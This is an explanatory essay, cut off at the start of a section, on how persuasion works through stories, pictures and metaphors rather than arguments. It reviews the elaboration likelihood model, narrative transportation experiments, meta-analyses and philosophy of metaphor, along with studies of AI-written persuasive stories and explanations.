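# Measuring how AI outputs persuade through imagery, narrative and metaphor

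## Persuasion with and without arguments

Persuasion is communication that changes what people believe, favour or do. Speakers, advertisers and campaigners have always mixed arguments with stories, comparisons and pictures, and AI systems now produce all of these on request. Someone who presents an argument invites the audience to check it. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether people also check stories, comparisons and pictures, and about what follows if they don't.

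Suppose that a town council is considering a speed limit of 20 miles an hour on Mill Road, where the limit is now 30, and that a campaign group asks a chatbot for leaflets in favour. It might get these four:

- An argument: "The council should cut the limit on Mill Road to 20. Drivers have injured eleven people there in five years, and a car at 20 stops in about half the distance it needs at 30."
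- A short story: "Joan Doyle has crossed Mill Road to the bakery every morning for forty years. In March a van came round the bend as she stepped off the kerb. She heard the brakes, and then her shopping was all over the road. Her neighbour fetches the bread now."
- A metaphor: "Mill Road is the town's front room, and we let strangers race through it."
- A description of a picture: "A child's red glove lies on the zebra crossing. Behind it, out of focus, are two headlights."

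The argument consists of propositions, which are claims that can be true or false and that people can support or dispute with reasons. A resident can ask whether eleven is the right number, and whether a lower limit would have prevented any of the injuries. She is then doing argument evaluation, which means weighing whether a claim is true and whether the reasons given support it. The glove gives her much less to dispute. If it still moves her to sign the petition, that is non-propositional persuasion, a change in belief, attitude or behaviour caused by how something is presented, beyond any effect of the claims and reasons it states.

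The leaflets don't divide neatly into those with arguments and those without. The story makes several claims about Joan Doyle that could be false, though it never mentions a speed limit. Many readers could turn the metaphor into a claim (people live here, and fast traffic intrudes on them), but philosophers dispute whether such a paraphrase captures what a metaphor means. The definition also doesn't determine how a reader thinks. A resident may reason with some care from the glove that children cross there and that drivers see them late.

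### Aristotle's three means

Aristotle, in the fourth century BC, held that a speech persuades through the character of the speaker, the emotions of the hearers or the argument itself. Only the argument proves anything, or seems to, but the other two also involve the hearers' judgement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* explains, hearers who find a speaker sensible, decent and well disposed towards them have grounds for trusting the advice. Emotions also depend on what people believe. For Aristotle, anger involves the thought that someone has slighted you undeservedly, so to make a jury angry, a speaker has to convince it that such a slight occurred. He objected to speaking "outside the subject", and to jurors who "surrender to one of the litigants without really judging". By that standard, the red glove is at least on the subject of Mill Road, while stirring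 music under a video about the speed limit would be harder to defend.

### The elaboration likelihood model

The most influential modern account of persuasion is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. By "elaboration" they mean thinking about the information in a message that bears on the issue. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) summarizes the model fairly before criticizing it, and the steps below roughly follow that summary.

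Thinking a message through takes effort, and people receive more messages than they can think through. How much effort they make depends on their motivation and ability. They are more motivated when the issue affects them personally, and some people enjoy thinking more than others. They are less able when they are distracted or know too little to follow the message. The amount of thought therefore varies along a continuum, from none about the issue to scrutiny of everything relevant. Near the high end, attitudes change by the central route, in which people weigh the arguments and the outcome depends on their judgement of them. Near the low end, attitudes change by the peripheral route, in which people rely on a cue such as an expert's name, a celebrity's face or the number of arguments. In between, both processes contribute. Attitudes formed by the central route should last longer, resist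 counter-persuasion better and predict behaviour more closely.

Central processing of a story or picture can be biased, since a person can think hard to protect a view she already holds. The same feature can also persuade in different ways. An attractive model in an advertisement can be a mere cue, but if the product is for beauty, her looks may count as evidence that it works. For a reader who has not decided whether to pay attention, she may be the reason to read on. A photograph of Mill Road could work in any of these ways, so labelling images "peripheral" in advance would be a mistake.

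Elaboration can't be observed directly, so Petty and Cacioppo inferred it by comparing two versions of a message, one with strong arguments and one with weak ones. People who think about the message will be more persuaded by the strong version, while people who don't will be persuaded about equally by both. The difference in persuasion therefore indicates how much people evaluate the arguments, and anything that narrows it has presumably reduced their thinking. In a 1976 experiment by Petty, Wells and Brock, for example, distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so.

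*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports a classic experiment. At the University of Missouri, 145 students listened to a recording that urged requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The experimenters told half the students that the change might come the following year, and the other half that it might come in ten years, too late to affect them. Some students believed that the recording was based on a report by a high-school class, and others that the report came from a national commission led by a Princeton professor. Each recording gave eight arguments, either all strong or all weak.

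The researchers measured attitudes on a standardised scale, where one unit is roughly the typical spread of opinion among the participants. When the exam threatened the students themselves, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 units, while the expert source beat the school class by only 0.1. When the exam was ten years off, the advantage of strong arguments fell to about 0.3 and the expert's rose to 0.7. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, which used magazine advertisements and replaced the professor with sports celebrities.

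The term "argument quality" is the weak point in this research. Petty and colleagues classed arguments as strong if they had drawn mostly favourable thoughts from an earlier group of students, and as weak if they had drawn mostly objections. This defines strength by audience response, regardless of logic. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (Areni and Lutz, 1988) found that the usual materials also confuse an argument's strength with its valence, or how favourable its content is. For example, the claim that an exam would certainly raise salaries a little differs in both respects from the claim that it might raise them a lot.

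The experiment also cannot show whether the students who cared about the issue marked down bad reasons or anecdotes. The strong recordings relied on statistics and data, while the weak ones used quotations, opinions and examples, such as one about the author's friend, who took an exam of this kind and now held a prestigious academic post. That example is a very small story, and the experiment gives no indication of how a good one would have fared.

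*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested the elaboration likelihood model by having OpenAI's GPT-4 try to change Americans' minds about immigration and school policy. The researchers expected a six-turn conversation to make people think more about the issue, and so to persuade them more than a single message would, but it was no more persuasive. This is evidence against either the idea that conversation increases elaboration or the idea that extra elaboration always helps the persuader. It is weaker evidence about the diagnostic test, because the researchers kept the arguments similar across conditions and did not compare strong arguments with weak ones.

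### One route or two

Kruglanski and Thompson accepted most of the findings but rejected the two routes. In their "unimodel", people always reach conclusions by combining evidence with a rule they already believe. Suppose Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, says that freon in household appliances destroys the ozone layer and that governments should therefore prohibit it. One listener believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be banned, combines this with Dr Smith's claim about freon, and supports a ban. Another has no view about ozone but believes that experts are right, so she supports the ban because Dr Smith is an expert. Petty and Cacioppo would put the first listener on the central route and the second on the peripheral one. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that both listeners reasoned from an "if" to a "then", and that only the content of their evidence differed.

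Kruglanski and Thompson argued that experiments had repeatedly found cues and arguments to behave in opposite ways because the experimenters had made the cues easy to process. In the 1981 study, a short statement identified the source, and eight developed arguments followed. Kruglanski and Thompson reviewed thirteen prominent studies and judged the cue easier to process in every one. In nine of them, it also came before the arguments. They reasoned that unmotivated people would use whatever was short and came first.

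To make a source's expertise take more effort to work out, researchers gave students at the University of Maryland a one-page résumé of a Mr Whittaker, whose career was either in university curriculum studies or in physical education for young children. The students then read his letter in favour of an exam. Among students whom the exam might affect, attitudes towards it averaged 0.22 with the expert and −0.95 with the non-expert, on a scale from −4 to 4. Students whom it would not affect showed no reliable difference. This reverses the usual result, in which expertise, the textbook peripheral cue, matters more to people with less reason to think about the message. In a second experiment, the expert source was no more persuasive than the non-expert for students who had to keep a nine-digit number in mind. A third experiment found this effect of distraction with the long résumé but not with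 a description of about 50 words.

These are good experiments, but they don't refute the older model. Petty and Cacioppo had already allowed that a source can serve as an argument when people think hard, and a page-long career history that readers have to study looks like such a case. In *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) replied to fifteen published commentaries, including one from Petty and colleagues. The experiments do show that researchers cannot infer a lack of reasoning from the kind of material that persuaded someone. A short argument and a short cue may both persuade a tired reader, and a long story may take more effort than either. The unimodel fits least well when it is hard to name the rule a person applied, such as when someone comes to like a brand because it keeps appearing beside puppies.

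### What "bypassing" can mean

Critics often say that emotive images and stories bypass judgement. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, product placement works by "bypassing the consumer's counter-arguing mechanisms". Counterarguing means thinking of objections to a message while receiving it. "Bypassing" can mean at least three different things: that people do not notice the influence, that they do not assess it, or that they would reject it on reflection.

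*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, collects definitions of manipulation that philosophers have built on these ideas. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Other philosophers define it as influence that produces behaviour without any input from deliberation. One of the political theorist Robert Goodin's criteria is whether the influence goes against the presumed will of the person influenced.

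Ordinary cases show that people can notice an influence, assess it or approve of it on reflection without doing all three. When a cafeteria manager puts the salads at eye level, most customers neither notice nor assess the arrangement, yet many would approve if someone pointed it out. A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung knows what it is for. It may give him no new claim to assess, and if he wants to quit he may be glad of it. A parent can't miss a child's nagging, and can weigh it up, give in for the sake of peace and resent it afterwards. A resident of Mill Road reads about Joan Doyle, sees that the leaflet is meant to move her, asks herself whether near-misses are common there and decides that they must be. A week later she learns that the road has one of the best safety records in the county. She noticed and assessed the influence, but on reflection she rejects the weight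 she gave it.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Researchers can ask people afterwards what they thought had influenced them. To test assessment, they can vary the strength of the arguments, as Petty did, or have people list their thoughts. To test reflection, they need to explain how the message worked and then ask for the person's view again, which experimenters do less often. Even a clear result on assessment depends on what counts as assessment. The listener who trusts Dr Smith has not assessed the chemistry of freon, but if Kruglanski and Thompson are right, she has assessed Dr Smith's credibility as evidence for the claim.

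Non-propositional persuasion also differs from deception and manipulation. Deception aims to create a false belief, and it can use an argument to do so, such as one based on a made-up statistic. An honest photograph can persuade without creating any false belief. "Manipulation" is usually a term of moral criticism for influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Whether a particular story or image is manipulative is an ethical question, and classifying it as non-propositional does not answer it.

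### How to read the numbers

Persuasion studies report results in a few standard forms. The simplest is the difference in percentage points between people who received a message and a control group who did not. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-4's messages moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, meaning that the average person shifted by that percentage of the attitude scale's range. Other studies use percentage points for the share of people who changed sides, so the two kinds of figure are not interchangeable.

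A large gap between two versions of a message is hard to interpret without a control group, because one version may persuade, the other may repel, or both. Petty and colleagues added a control group of students who had heard no recording, and they scored −0.18 on the standardised scale. Strong arguments on a personally relevant issue produced a clearly higher score, about 0.6. Weak arguments from the school class produced about −0.6, which suggests, though not reliably, that they drove people away from the message's position.

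A standardised difference, written d, makes studies with different scales comparable. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within the groups:

d = (average with the message − average without it) / standard deviation

The variant g adds a slight correction for small samples. If attitudes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a shift of 3 points gives d = 0.12. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If d = 0.2 and scores follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the people who saw the message score above the control group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

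A correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities go together, from −1 to 1. Two questionnaires that measure nearly the same thing correlate strongly. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) reports values from .73 to .86 between a scale of narrative engagement and one of narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. The number of arguments that Petty's students could recall had almost no relation to their agreement (r = .05 for strong arguments and −.09 for weak ones), so memory does not explain the persuasion. When r compares two groups of equal size, d = 2r / √(1 − r²), so an r of .10 corresponds to a d of about 0.20. A correlation between two things that researchers only measured does not show which caused which.

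Every estimate has some error, which a 95 per cent confidence interval expresses as a range. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true value. For the 3-point shift, with 300 people in each group, the interval runs from about −1 to 7. This includes zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. With 1,500 in each group, it runs from about 1.2 to 4.8. Error also limits claims that two messages work equally well. Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect differences between their messages of more than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a one-point advantage for conversation.

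## How stories persuade

The leaflet about Joan Doyle never mentions a speed limit, but a campaign group could reasonably expect it to win signatures. Psychologists usually explain this kind of persuasion by absorption, meaning that someone caught up in a story stops looking for objections to it. Experiments provide good evidence that stories change minds, but much weaker evidence that absorption is the reason. On average, stories persuade only slightly more than plain factual messages, and in some comparisons researchers find no advantage.

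### What makes a text a story

A narrative, or story, is a connected series of events. Green and Appel use three criteria from the communication researcher Michael Dahlstrom: a narrative has characters, its events happen over time, and some of those events cause others. The characters may be people or person-like things such as talking animals.

The Joan Doyle leaflet meets all three criteria in under fifty words, though the reader has to infer part of the causality, because the leaflet doesn't explain why a neighbour now fetches the bread. The claim that drivers have injured eleven people in five years also involves people and a period of time, but it is a count and doesn't describe one event leading to another. Texts can be more or less narrative, and the category includes both a patient's three-sentence testimonial and a television series that runs for years, so two studies of "narrative"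 may have tested very different things.

### From absorption to belief

In 1993 the psychologist Richard Gerrig compared readers to travellers who leave home, lose sight of part of it and come back slightly changed. Green and Brock built a theory of persuasion on this comparison in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). They defined narrative transportation as absorption in a story, with attention, emotion and mental imagery all focused on its events.

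According to the theory, suspense, vivid scenes and sympathetic characters absorb a reader. While absorbed, she is less able to recall outside facts that might contradict the story and less willing to spoil her enjoyment by arguing with it. She therefore does less counterarguing and ends up with beliefs that fit the story. Someone reading about Joan Doyle, for example, pictures the kerb, hears the brakes and doesn't ask how many people cross Mill Road safely every day.

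Green and Brock expected this for several reasons. They drew on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people believe what they read by default and that disbelieving takes extra effort. Stories also tend to imply beliefs without stating them, and people usually read them for entertainment, so little prompts them to read critically. In an earlier experiment by Gerrig and Deborah Prentice, readers seemed to adopt false claims from a piece of fiction, such as that mental illness is contagious, as beliefs about the real world.

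The theory also links transportation to attitude change in ways that do not depend on counterarguing. An imagined event may shape attitudes much as a first-hand experience does. Readers may also become attached to a character and give more weight to what that character believes or suffers. Many researchers now concentrate on identification, in which a reader temporarily loses self-awareness and takes on a character's perspective and goals. Identification often accompanies transportation but is distinct from it. A reader can be gripped by the account of the van while picturing Joan from across the street, and can like Joan without taking her perspective. Green and Appel cite several studies in which identification helped explain attitude change.

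Green and Brock argued that transportation is a different kind of thinking from elaboration, not just a lesser degree of it. A person who elaborates on a message draws on her own knowledge and opinions to evaluate it, whereas a transported reader concentrates on the story. Later findings have made this contrast less clear. Green and Appel describe a study in which people who were more transported also thought more about themselves and the real world. Stories remind people of their own past. Memories that fit a story strengthen its message, but memories that contradict it can make readers critical and interrupt their absorption. A resident who once had to jump back from a van on Mill Road will find Joan's story easy to accept, while one who has crossed there without trouble since childhood may not. Both are comparing the story with their own evidence, which is much like evaluating an argument.

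The first link, from features of the text to absorption, is also poorly understood. Kinnebrock and Bilandzic, in *How to Make a Story Work*, observed that it was generally unclear which attributes of a text make it immersive and persuasive. *Effects of Narrative Transportation on Persuasion* (van Laer, de Ruyter and Wetzels, 2012) pooled a decade of studies, and the reader seemed to matter more than the writing. Transportation correlated at .27 with readers' general tendency to be transported and at .22 with familiarity with the topic, but only at about .1 with sympathetic characters or an easily imagined plot. Perceived realism is also related to transportation. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (Green, 2004), 152 students read about a gay man at his college fraternity's reunion, and those who found the story more realistic were also more transported, either because realism drew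 them in or because absorption made the story seem real.

### Measuring absorption

Most of this research depends on a questionnaire, Green and Brock's Transportation Scale. After finishing a story, readers rate fifteen statements from 1 to 7. These include "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", "The narrative affected me emotionally" and "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative", which is scored in reverse. Four of the statements are about vivid images of particular characters or things in the story. Total scores range from 15 to 105.

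Scores on the transportation scale vary with what happens in a story. Green and Brock wrote two versions of a story about a little girl at a shopping mall. The version in which a man murders her averaged 74, and the one in which a clown's bubbles make her giggle averaged 62. Scores had almost no correlation with how much people enjoy thinking (r = .09), which is some evidence that transportation is distinct from elaboration.

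A questionnaire can measure an experience that only the reader has access to, but readers give a single rating, from memory, to absorption that rises and falls. One of the statements is "The events in the narrative have changed my life", so the scale partly measures the effect it is supposed to predict. In Green and Brock's first experiment, students also reported their beliefs before they rated their absorption, so a student who had just agreed with everything the story implied might well have concluded that it had absorbed her.

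Researchers can record heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity moment by moment without interrupting the reader, but these signals are hard to interpret. A racing heart can mean suspense, disgust or annoyance. Green and Appel warn against inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region that takes part in many processes, and advise researchers to check such data against what people report. None of these signals shows by itself that a reader has stopped counterarguing or changed her mind.

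### Green and Brock's experiments

Green and Brock reported four experiments with undergraduates at Ohio State University. In the first three, students read "Murder at the Mall", nine pages adapted from Sherwin Nuland's bestseller *How We Die*. In this true story, a psychiatric patient stabs a small girl named Katie to death while she is out with her older sister. Nuland told it to explain the physiology of dying. The researchers asked the students about beliefs that the story implies but doesn't state: whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised, how common stabbings are, and whether people generally get what they deserve.

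In the first experiment, the researchers divided 97 students into a more absorbed and a less absorbed half. The more absorbed half scored an average of 96 out of 120 for supporting restrictions on psychiatric patients, and the other half averaged 87, a gap of about 0.40 standard deviations. The gap was smaller in the next two experiments, at about 0.14 and 0.16 standard deviations. None of the three gaps was statistically reliable alone, but the pooled result was, and the pooled results for the other beliefs were in the same direction.

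These figures compare different kinds of reader, so they can't show that absorption changed anyone's beliefs. Students who already feared violent strangers may have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock measured the beliefs of 50 students five to nine weeks before they read the story, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. This rules out that explanation but not others, such as that some people more readily go along with whatever they read.

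A better test is to change how absorbed people are, but this proved difficult. The researchers told some students to read as if they were an actor preparing to play Katie's sister, which made no reliable difference. They told others to look for words a fourth-grader, aged nine or ten, wouldn't know. That lowered absorption a little, but several students admitted they had got caught up in the story and forgotten the task.

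The manipulation worked in the fourth experiment, which used a less gripping story. In it, a boy and his dog are starving on drifting ice, neither attacks the other, and a pilot rescues them both. Students who read normally averaged 63.8 on the Transportation Scale, and those who looked for difficult words averaged 59.0. On a seven-point measure of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, the normal readers averaged 4.86 and those looking for difficult words averaged 4.65. A control group of 135 students, who read an unrelated story or none, averaged 4.50. Compared with the control group, the story shifted normal readers' beliefs by about 0.6 standard deviations, and the distracting task reduced that shift by more than half.

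This is good evidence that the story changed beliefs and that reading it with attention mattered, but not very good evidence for transportation in particular. Distraction also makes strong arguments less persuasive, as Brock had found with Petty and Wells in 1976. We would expect this result whether absorbed readers stop criticizing a story or attentive readers think about it and find it convincing. The readers who hunted for words also remembered slightly less of the plot. When Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a short memory test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant (p = .10), though it remained significant when they used a different measure of comprehension.

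Green and Brock tried to measure counterarguing the usual way, by having people list their thoughts and counting those for and against the message. This failed because readers of "Murder at the Mall" wrote things like "Horrifying", which is neither. They took this as a sign that readers were not evaluating the story's implications. But a story that states no position gives readers little to write objections to, so the lists would probably have looked much the same either way.

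In the second experiment, 69 students went back over the text and circled any "false notes", meaning things that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed readers circled about 4 on average, and the less absorbed about 10.5. This is the paper's most direct support for the idea that absorption suppresses criticism. But the students circled the false notes after reading, so noticing implausible details may instead have made some of them less absorbed. The sample was too small to test whether fewer false notes explained the difference in beliefs.

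In all four experiments, it made little difference whether the researchers presented the story as fact or as fiction. In the third, the story persuaded students about as well when it was labeled "a physician's dream" as when it was labeled a newspaper report. Many students in the first three experiments misremembered which label they had been given, but in the fourth, each student had to confirm the label before reading, and the result was the same. A reader can know that Joan Doyle is invented and still think that Mill Road is dangerous after reading about her. That may be a mistake or a sensible response to a plausible example.

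### Stories against other messages

Green and Brock never compared a story with an argument, but many other researchers have, and several meta-analyses have averaged the results. The averages seem to conflict. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found correlations of .17 to .23 between exposure to a narrative and beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour consistent with it. *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) found a correlation of only .063. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) found a small advantage for narratives that was still present weeks later. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence* (Xu, 2023) found no significant difference between the two.

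| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Evidence | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | Narrative against various controls, including no message or an unrelated one | Up to 7,376 people per outcome | r = .17 to .23 (d about 0.35 to 0.47) |
| Shen and colleagues | Health narrative against non-narrative health message | 34 comparisons, 9,330 people | r = .063 (d about 0.13) |
| Oschatz and Marker | Narrative against non-narrative message, at once and after a delay | 14 studies, 2,834 people at first measurement | d = 0.14 at once, 0.16 later |
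| Xu | Narrative evidence against statistical evidence | 65 comparisons, 13,113 people | r = .016 (d about 0.03) |

Differences in the comparison groups explain most of the conflict. Suppose one group of residents reads about Joan Doyle, another reads the injury figures and a third reads nothing. Comparing the first group with the third measures the story's whole effect, including any effect of reminding people that fast vans use Mill Road, while comparing it with the second measures only how much more the story persuaded people than the figures did. As Oschatz and Marker point out, Braddock and Dillard accepted studies whose control groups had seen no message or an unrelated one, and studies that compared people before and after a story. In the other three meta-analyses, all the control groups received a competing message.

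Only the comparison with a competing message helps test whether stories persuade by their form, and it is an imperfect test. A form effect is the difference in persuasion between two versions of a message that make the same claims in different forms, but Joan's story and the injury figures make different claims.

The choice of control group probably also explains why findings on beliefs differ. Braddock and Dillard found a clear effect on beliefs (r = .17), while Oschatz and Marker found that narratives had larger effects than other messages on attitudes (d = 0.17) and intentions (d = 0.16) but not on beliefs (d = 0.02). A story and a leaflet of facts can both teach people something, so neither need change beliefs more than the other. The story could still have a further effect on how people feel about an issue or what they plan to do. Oschatz and Marker's result on beliefs is uncertain,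 however, because it rests on five studies and its confidence interval (−0.12 to 0.17) leaves room for an effect as large as the overall average.

The results of Shen and colleagues and of Xu differ less than they appear to, because their intervals overlap. Xu's runs from −.014 to .045, and that of Shen and colleagues runs from about .02 to .10, calculated from their reported p-value. The messages compared with narratives also differed, and statistics may be more persuasive than health leaflets in general. An older meta-analysis by Allen and Preiss, which Shen and colleagues discuss, found statistical evidence more persuasive than narratives (r = .101). Results also varied by topic. Xu found narratives more persuasive in health messages about prevention, while Shen and colleagues found an advantage for prevention and screening but none for quitting smoking or drinking (r = −.008, from only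 five comparisons).

Shen and colleagues' data don't show that audio and video stories persuade better than printed ones. Audio and video stories had a statistically significant advantage (r = .086) and printed stories did not (r = .048, p = .058), but the difference between the two was not significant (p = .334). Braddock and Dillard also found no difference by medium. Length may matter more than medium. Printed stories of 400 words or longer had an average effect of r = .071, compared with .007 for shorter ones.

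Low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting an effect that exists, adds to the confusion. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of d = 0.13, a study needs about 1,860 people, split evenly between two groups. The median comparison in Shen and colleagues' collection had about 144 people, and even the largest had only 1,533. With so few people in most comparisons, results can be expected to vary widely, and these ranged from −.28 to .23. Pooling the studies gives a better estimate of the overall average, but the samples soon become too small again when researchers look separately at print, beliefs or smoking.

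Small studies are also prone to publication bias. If journals prefer significant results, a small study is more likely to be published when chance has exaggerated its effect, which makes the average too high. Oschatz and Marker found no sign of this in the delayed effects, but they had only fourteen studies to examine and urged caution. If such a bias favoured stories, their true advantage would be smaller than the positive averages suggest, and correcting for it would not raise Xu's near-zero result.

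According to the elaboration likelihood model, attitudes that people form without much scrutiny should fade faster. If stories persuade by suppressing scrutiny, their lead over other messages should shrink over time. In Oschatz and Marker's studies it did not, at delays that ranged from one day to six months and averaged 62 days. Attitudes may still have faded at the same rate after both kinds of message, but the result counts against treating stories as a shortcut whose effects wear off once people start to think.

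Transportation explains little of the advantage. Using the seven studies that had measured involvement in the story, Oschatz and Marker estimated that narratives transported people more and that transportation was related to persuasion, but the effect through transportation accounted for only about 0.01 of a total advantage of 0.14. This indirect effect was not significant for delayed outcomes. The test had little power, so it cannot rule out a larger role. Van Laer and colleagues found that transportation correlates with attitudes (.11) and intentions (.22), but such correlations have the same weakness as Green and Brock's first three experiments.

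On the best estimates, a story beats a factual message by about an eighth of a standard deviation in health communication. About 55 per cent of people who saw the story would score above the average of those who saw the facts. An effect of this size might matter to a public health agency with a million readers, but it doesn't support the idea that stories overpower judgement.

### Stories written by AI

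Language models can write stories on any theme at almost no cost, so even a small persuasive advantage is useful to a campaigner. *Can AI tell good stories?* (Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu, 2024), an early test with GPT-4, found that AI-written stories provoked about as much counterarguing as human ones, or less. Readers who were told that an AI had written a story were less transported by it.

Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, compared stories written by students with stories written by ChatGPT. They gave 100 German students 50 minutes each to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a set topic, such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023 they gave the same 100 topics to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Each of 380 other people read one of the 200 stories, without any mention of AI.

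The students' stories were slightly more transporting, averaging 4.90 out of 7 against 4.65 (d = 0.21, interval 0.01 to 0.41). Readers enjoyed the two kinds equally, found them equally original and could not reliably tell them apart. The students used far more personal pronouns, especially "I" and "me", and in a statistical analysis, pronouns accounted for most of the difference in transportation. First-person narration may plausibly help transport readers by giving them a point of view to adopt. But no experiment varied the pronouns, so the stories with more of them may have been more transporting for other reasons.

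The study measured no beliefs or attitudes, and none of the writers was trying to persuade, so it doesn't show that people are more persuasive storytellers than machines. The students were also amateurs, and GPT-3.5 is several generations behind current models. Appel and colleagues cite contrary results from Raffloer and Green, in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students. Readers' beliefs about who wrote a story may matter more than who actually wrote it. In earlier experiments by Messingschlager and Appel, an AI label on contemporary fiction reduced transportation by about 0.45 standard deviations, roughly twice the difference between the students' stories and ChatGPT's.

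A trial that measured persuasion itself found weaker support for AI-written stories. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American parents to read one of three messages about climate change. The first was a factual report on two versions of the year 2050, with and without strong climate policies. The second was a letter written by GPT-4 that presented the same content as if from someone living in 2050. The third was a similar letter from the parent's own child, for which the parent supplied the child's name, age, gender and location. The researchers then measured support for a package of climate policies and gave each parent a 50-cent bonus to keep or donate to a tree-planting charity.

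Compared with the report, the letters made parents feel more empathy for people in 2050, and made the good future seem better and the bad one worse. They had no detectable effect on the two main outcomes, policy support and donations. On a seven-point scale, policy support was 0.01 points lower with the stranger's letter than with the report, and 0.05 points lower with the child's letter. The intervals exclude gains of more than about 0.2 points. Donations were three or four percentage points higher with the letters, a difference that could be due to chance. Making the letter personal had no measurable additional effect.

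As planned in advance, the analysis included only the 1,654 parents who had read about both futures. More of them came from the report group (659) than from the letter groups (515 and 480), so the groups may no longer have been comparable. If the parents who abandoned the letters were less sympathetic, their absence would have made the letters look more persuasive than they were, which would make the letters' failure more striking. The trial also had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.14, so it could have missed an advantage of the size that the meta-analyses found.

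The empathy result shows why correlations in the rest of this literature should be read with caution. Parents who felt more empathy also supported the policies more, by about half a point for each point of empathy. The letters raised empathy by about 0.6 points, so if empathy had caused the support, they should have raised support by about 0.3 points, but they didn't. Lower expectations may have cancelled the gain, since parents who read the letters thought the good future less likely than parents who read the report did. Or perhaps empathy changes support little, and people who care about climate policy are more easily moved by letters about it. Studies that correlate transportation with belief face the same problem, and most of them lack a randomized comparison that could reveal it.

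Some research on AI uses "narrative" in a looser sense. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a table of facts whether a student had passed a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and some also saw a paragraph explaining it in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive prose. The explanations led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate. These paragraphs give reasons and have no plot, so transportation probably doesn't account for the effect. People may have found the reasons convincing, or they may have taken fluent prose as a sign that the model was reliable.

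## How metaphors steer reasoning

The third Mill Road leaflet reads, "Mill Road is the town's front room, and we let strangers race through it." The first half is literally false, but no resident would bother to object to it for that reason. The sentence still seems to favour a lower speed limit. Philosophers disagree about whether it does so by making a claim. If it doesn't, readers have no claim to dispute. Psychologists disagree about how much such metaphors change opinions. The best-known experiments found large effects, but later ones found small effects or none.

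### What a metaphor conveys

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of another, the source. Here the target is a road and the source is a room. Max Black defended an "interaction view" of metaphor in *More about metaphor*. His standard example was "Man is a wolf". A reader recalls common beliefs about wolves, true or not, such as that they are fierce and hungry, and applies to people those that fit. This makes human fierceness more noticeable and gentleness less so. The leaflet's metaphor works the same way. It emphasizes that families live on Mill Road and suggests that drivers should behave like guests, while drawing attention away from the fact that roads are for driving.

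Black thought that a reader could spell out many of these implications, but that the list would not have the same effect as the metaphor. A list gives every item equal weight, whereas the reader of a metaphor has to find the implications and sense which matter most. An opponent can therefore dispute one item after another ("most of those drivers live here too") without rebutting the metaphor as a whole.

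Donald Davidson disagreed in *What Metaphors Mean* (1978). He accepted that nobody can paraphrase a metaphor, but only because "there is nothing there to paraphrase". For Davidson, the words in a metaphor have only their literal meaning. A metaphor can make someone notice a fact without stating it, just as a bump on the head can. Kwesi (2019), in *Semantic Meaning and Content*, describes this as a causal account, in which the "something more" people find in a metaphor is an effect on them and not a proposition. On this view, a resident can dispute whatever she came to believe after reading the leaflet, but the only claim in the leaflet was that a road is a room.

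Black (1979) replied that if Davidson was right, philosophers could discard much of what they had written about metaphor. A simpler objection is that people do treat metaphors as claims. If a resident calls a councillor the developers' puppet, the councillor can deny it, and the neighbours can ask about her votes and donations because they know roughly what would count as evidence.

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp's account accommodates both observations. She holds that speakers can use metaphors to make claims, which hearers can roughly restate and deny. But a metaphor also supplies a perspective, which is a tendency to notice some features of a thing, treat them as central, use them to explain other features, and respond with matching feelings. A perspective is neither true nor false, though it can mislead. An opponent of the lower limit might answer the claim by denying that traffic spoils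 life on Mill Road, then offer a rival perspective by calling the road "the town's main artery".

If Davidson is right, everything a metaphor adds to the literal meaning of its words is non-propositional persuasion. If Camp is right, part of it is ordinary assertion in unusual words. In that case, an experiment showing that a metaphor changed people's minds does not yet show a form effect, because the metaphor may have given them an extra claim to believe.

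### From comparison to remedy

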